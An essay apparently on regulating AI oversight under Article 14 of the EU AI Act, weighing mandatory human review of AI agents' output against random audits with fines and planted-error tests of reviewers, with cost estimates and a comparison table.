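Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but not a review of everything they produce. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. It sets no minimum for how many errors they must find. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European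 Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most software changes and consulting reports fall outside these categories.

One argument against mandatory review is that it can cost more than it saves when errors are rare. If the hypothetical agent gets 2% of documents wrong, a $4 review prevents an average of $1.20 in losses, so the requirement would waste $2.80 per document. That waste would grow as the agent made fewer errors.

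A more serious objection is that reviewers may approve work without reading it. A mandate doesn't change the share of losses a firm bears, so a firm with little liability will want the cheapest review that meets the requirement. Suppose the error rate is 10% and the firm bears 20% of losses. A careful review costs $4 and saves the firm $1.20 in liability, for a net cost of $2.80. A skim that finds 5% of errors costs 50 cents and saves 10 cents, for a net cost of 40 cents, so the firm chooses the skim. The document then carries a person's approval, which may lead later readers to check it less.

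This concern is realistic, since reviewers at the software company that doubled its output were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment before the increase. A regulator would also find it hard to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective.

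### Random audits as an alternative

A regulator could instead recheck a random sample of finished work and fine the firm for each error it finds. If the regulator samples a share a of the documents, finds a share g of the errors in them and charges a fine F, each undetected error costs the firm an average of

b × k2 + a × g × F.

Suppose the regulator rechecks 2% of documents, at $20 each, and finds 90% of the errors in them. If the firm bears 20% of the $100 loss from each error, a fine of about $4,400 per error found would raise its expected cost per error from $20 to the full $100. The break-even error rate would return to 6.7%. The audits would cost an average of 40 cents per document.

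The table compares the total cost per document under each rule, including checks, audits and everyone's losses from errors. It leaves out fines, which only move money from the firm to the government.

| Hypothetical rule | Total cost at a 2% error rate | Total cost at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Mandatory review, done carefully | $4.80 | $8.00 |
| Mandatory review, skimmed | $2.40 | $10.00 |
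| Random audits with fines | $2.40 | $8.40 |

Audits do nearly as well as careful review when errors are common and cost much less when they are rare, because the firm checks only when checking is worthwhile. The regulator doesn't need to know the error rate in advance, but it does need good estimates of the harm from each error and how often victims recover their losses, since too high a fine would make firms check too much.

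Fines have the same problem as liability if a firm can't pay, but auditing a random sample gives earlier warning than a lawsuit over one disaster. If the hypothetical firm produced 1,000 documents a week at a 10% error rate and checked none, it would owe about $8,000 in fines each week. The regulator could order it to check its work, or to stop, before its debts became too large. Like inspections of drug factories, the audits would have to be unannounced, and the firm could not be allowed to choose or correct the sample.

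Audits work poorly for rare disasters. If one change in 10,000 is dangerous and the regulator samples 2% of changes, it would find about one dangerous change for every 560,000 changes made. Mandatory review makes more sense for these risks, provided it covers only the riskiest changes or decisions.

A regulator can also audit the reviewers by planting errors in their work, as Yin, Su and Li propose employers do. Ten planted errors would be enough to distinguish a careful reviewer who finds 60% of errors from one who skims and finds 5%. If the regulator required reviewers to catch at least three of the ten, the careful reviewer would pass about 99% of the time and the skimmer about 1%. This would make a vague duty of effective oversight measurable, but only for the kinds of error the regulator knows how to imitate.
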